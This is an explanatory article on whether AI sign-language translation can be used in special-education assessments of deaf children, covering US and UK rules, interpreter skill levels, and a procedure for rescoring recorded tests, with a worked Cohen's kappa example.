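When an American school assesses whether a child has a disability and needs special education, it must use the child's native language or other mode of communication, in the "form most likely to yield accurate information". The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Title 34*, allow an exception only if this is clearly not feasible. The U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.29 Native language* (2017) defines a deaf child's native language as the mode of communication the child normally uses, such as sign language. An avatar signing standard ASL may not satisfy the rule if the child normally uses a more English-based form of signing.

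Several other requirements in eCFR bear on AI:

- The school must use each test only for purposes for which it is valid and reliable. If the publisher validated a test with fluent human assessors, that evidence doesn't cover a version in which software translates the answers.
- Trained and knowledgeable people must give the test and follow the publisher's instructions.
- The results must reflect what the child knows and can do, not her hearing loss or difficulty speaking, unless the test is meant to measure those skills.
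- The school can't rely on any single test to decide whether a child has a disability or what education she needs.

The regulations don't mention AI interpretation, and a school could argue that software makes a signed test feasible where no signer is available. But the school would still need to show that the results were accurate for the child being tested. It could never lawfully rely on an AI-translated score alone, since qualified professionals and the parents have to consider information from several sources.

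In England and Wales, by contrast, the Equality Act 2010 requires exam boards to make reasonable adjustments if their arrangements would put a disabled candidate at a substantial disadvantage, as JCQ explains. This can mean providing a BSL interpreter for the questions, but the Act doesn't give candidates a general right to answer in BSL, as the single-word rule shows. Boards also don't have to change the standard they are testing, so a reading test can still require reading.

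### When the school's own interpreter falls short

Not every school has a good interpreter to use instead of AI. Schick, Williams and Kupermintz (2006) warn in *Look Who's Being Left Behind* that full access to a hearing classroom can be difficult even with a highly qualified interpreter, and many school interpreters are less skilled than that.

In the United States, schools can measure these skills with the Educational Interpreter Performance Assessment (EIPA), which is scored from 0 to 5. *The Educational Interpreter Performance Assessment*, by Schick and Williams, describes it as an evaluation of interpreting in a classroom setting. Researchers estimate that an interpreter who scores 3.0 conveys roughly 60% to 70% of the information in a lesson. Much of this is individual words and phrases, and the connections between ideas are often lost. A later survey of 324 current and former school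 interpreters still found low scores, but it recruited people partly through social media, so it can't give a reliable national figure.

British exam rules don't guarantee a high standard of signing. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) says that the person who signs the questions should ideally have at least a Level 3 British Sign Language qualification and aspire towards Level 6.

Poor interpreting in lessons can lower a deaf child's score on a later test. Clemson University's *Why educational interpreter credentials are vital* points out that deaf adults can ask for clarification and rarely take tests on what an interpreter has just told them, whereas schoolchildren regularly do take such tests. If a child missed a third of her science lessons through poor interpreting, even a perfectly translated test will show the gap in her knowledge without showing what caused it. American schools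 can't classify a child as disabled if the main reason is a lack of proper teaching in reading or maths, so the assessment team should ask about the interpreter's skills as well as the child's.

These findings weaken the case for relying on whichever interpreter the school already employs, but they don't show that AI would do better. An interpreter's EIPA score can't be compared with a system's benchmark score, so a school would have to test both on the same children and questions.

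### Scoring again from the video

American schools normally have 60 days from the parents' consent to complete a first evaluation, unless the state sets a different limit. That is usually enough time for two people to watch the recording of a 40-question test, which would take each of them 40 minutes at a minute per answer.

1. The school films the whole test, saves every question as the child saw it, and keeps both at least until the parents can no longer challenge the result.
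2. Two fluent assessors who know the subject score the video separately. At least one should be used to children's signing, and neither should see the AI's translation or the other's marks.
3. Someone else compares the two sets of marks and calculates how well they agree.
4. The assessors watch each disputed answer together and settle the mark. If the signing is too unclear to settle it, a fluent examiner asks the child a similar new question.
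5. Only then do they read the AI's translation and record its errors, so that the school learns whether to keep using it.
6. The team that decides on the child's education, including her parents, receives the corrected score with the other evidence. The school makes no placement decision before this.

pepnet 2's *Sign Language Interpreters*, advice for schools and colleges, already recommends that interpreters work in teams to improve accuracy and neutrality. Separate scoring adds a way to measure how often the two people disagree.

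Suppose both assessors mark 26 of the child's 40 answers right and ten wrong. Each also accepts two answers that the other rejects. They agree on 36 answers, or 90%, but would have agreed on some by chance. Each marked 70% of the answers right, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa removes this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76

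A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.76 is fairly good. One child's test is too short to judge the assessors, so the school should combine results from many children. If kappa stays low, the scoring guide may be unclear or an assessor may need more training.

Good agreement doesn't settle this child's result, however. Both assessors gave her 28 marks, but for different answers. Her final score could be anything from 26 to 30, depending on how they resolve the four disputed answers. The pass mark is 27, so they have to go through those answers even though their totals match.

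When two people score every answer, the AI saves almost no work in a formal assessment. It may be more useful in ordinary lessons. American rules treat a teacher's quick check for lesson planning separately from a special education evaluation. If software misreads an answer in a practice quiz, the teacher can ask the child again, as long as the quiz isn't kept in the child's file as evidence of what the child can't do.

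A small school may not have two fluent assessors. With the parents' permission, it could send the recording to assessors in another district, and a state could pay for a panel to serve all its schools. Only the decision to move the child needs to wait for her corrected score, and the school can give her an interpreter and extra teaching in the meantime.
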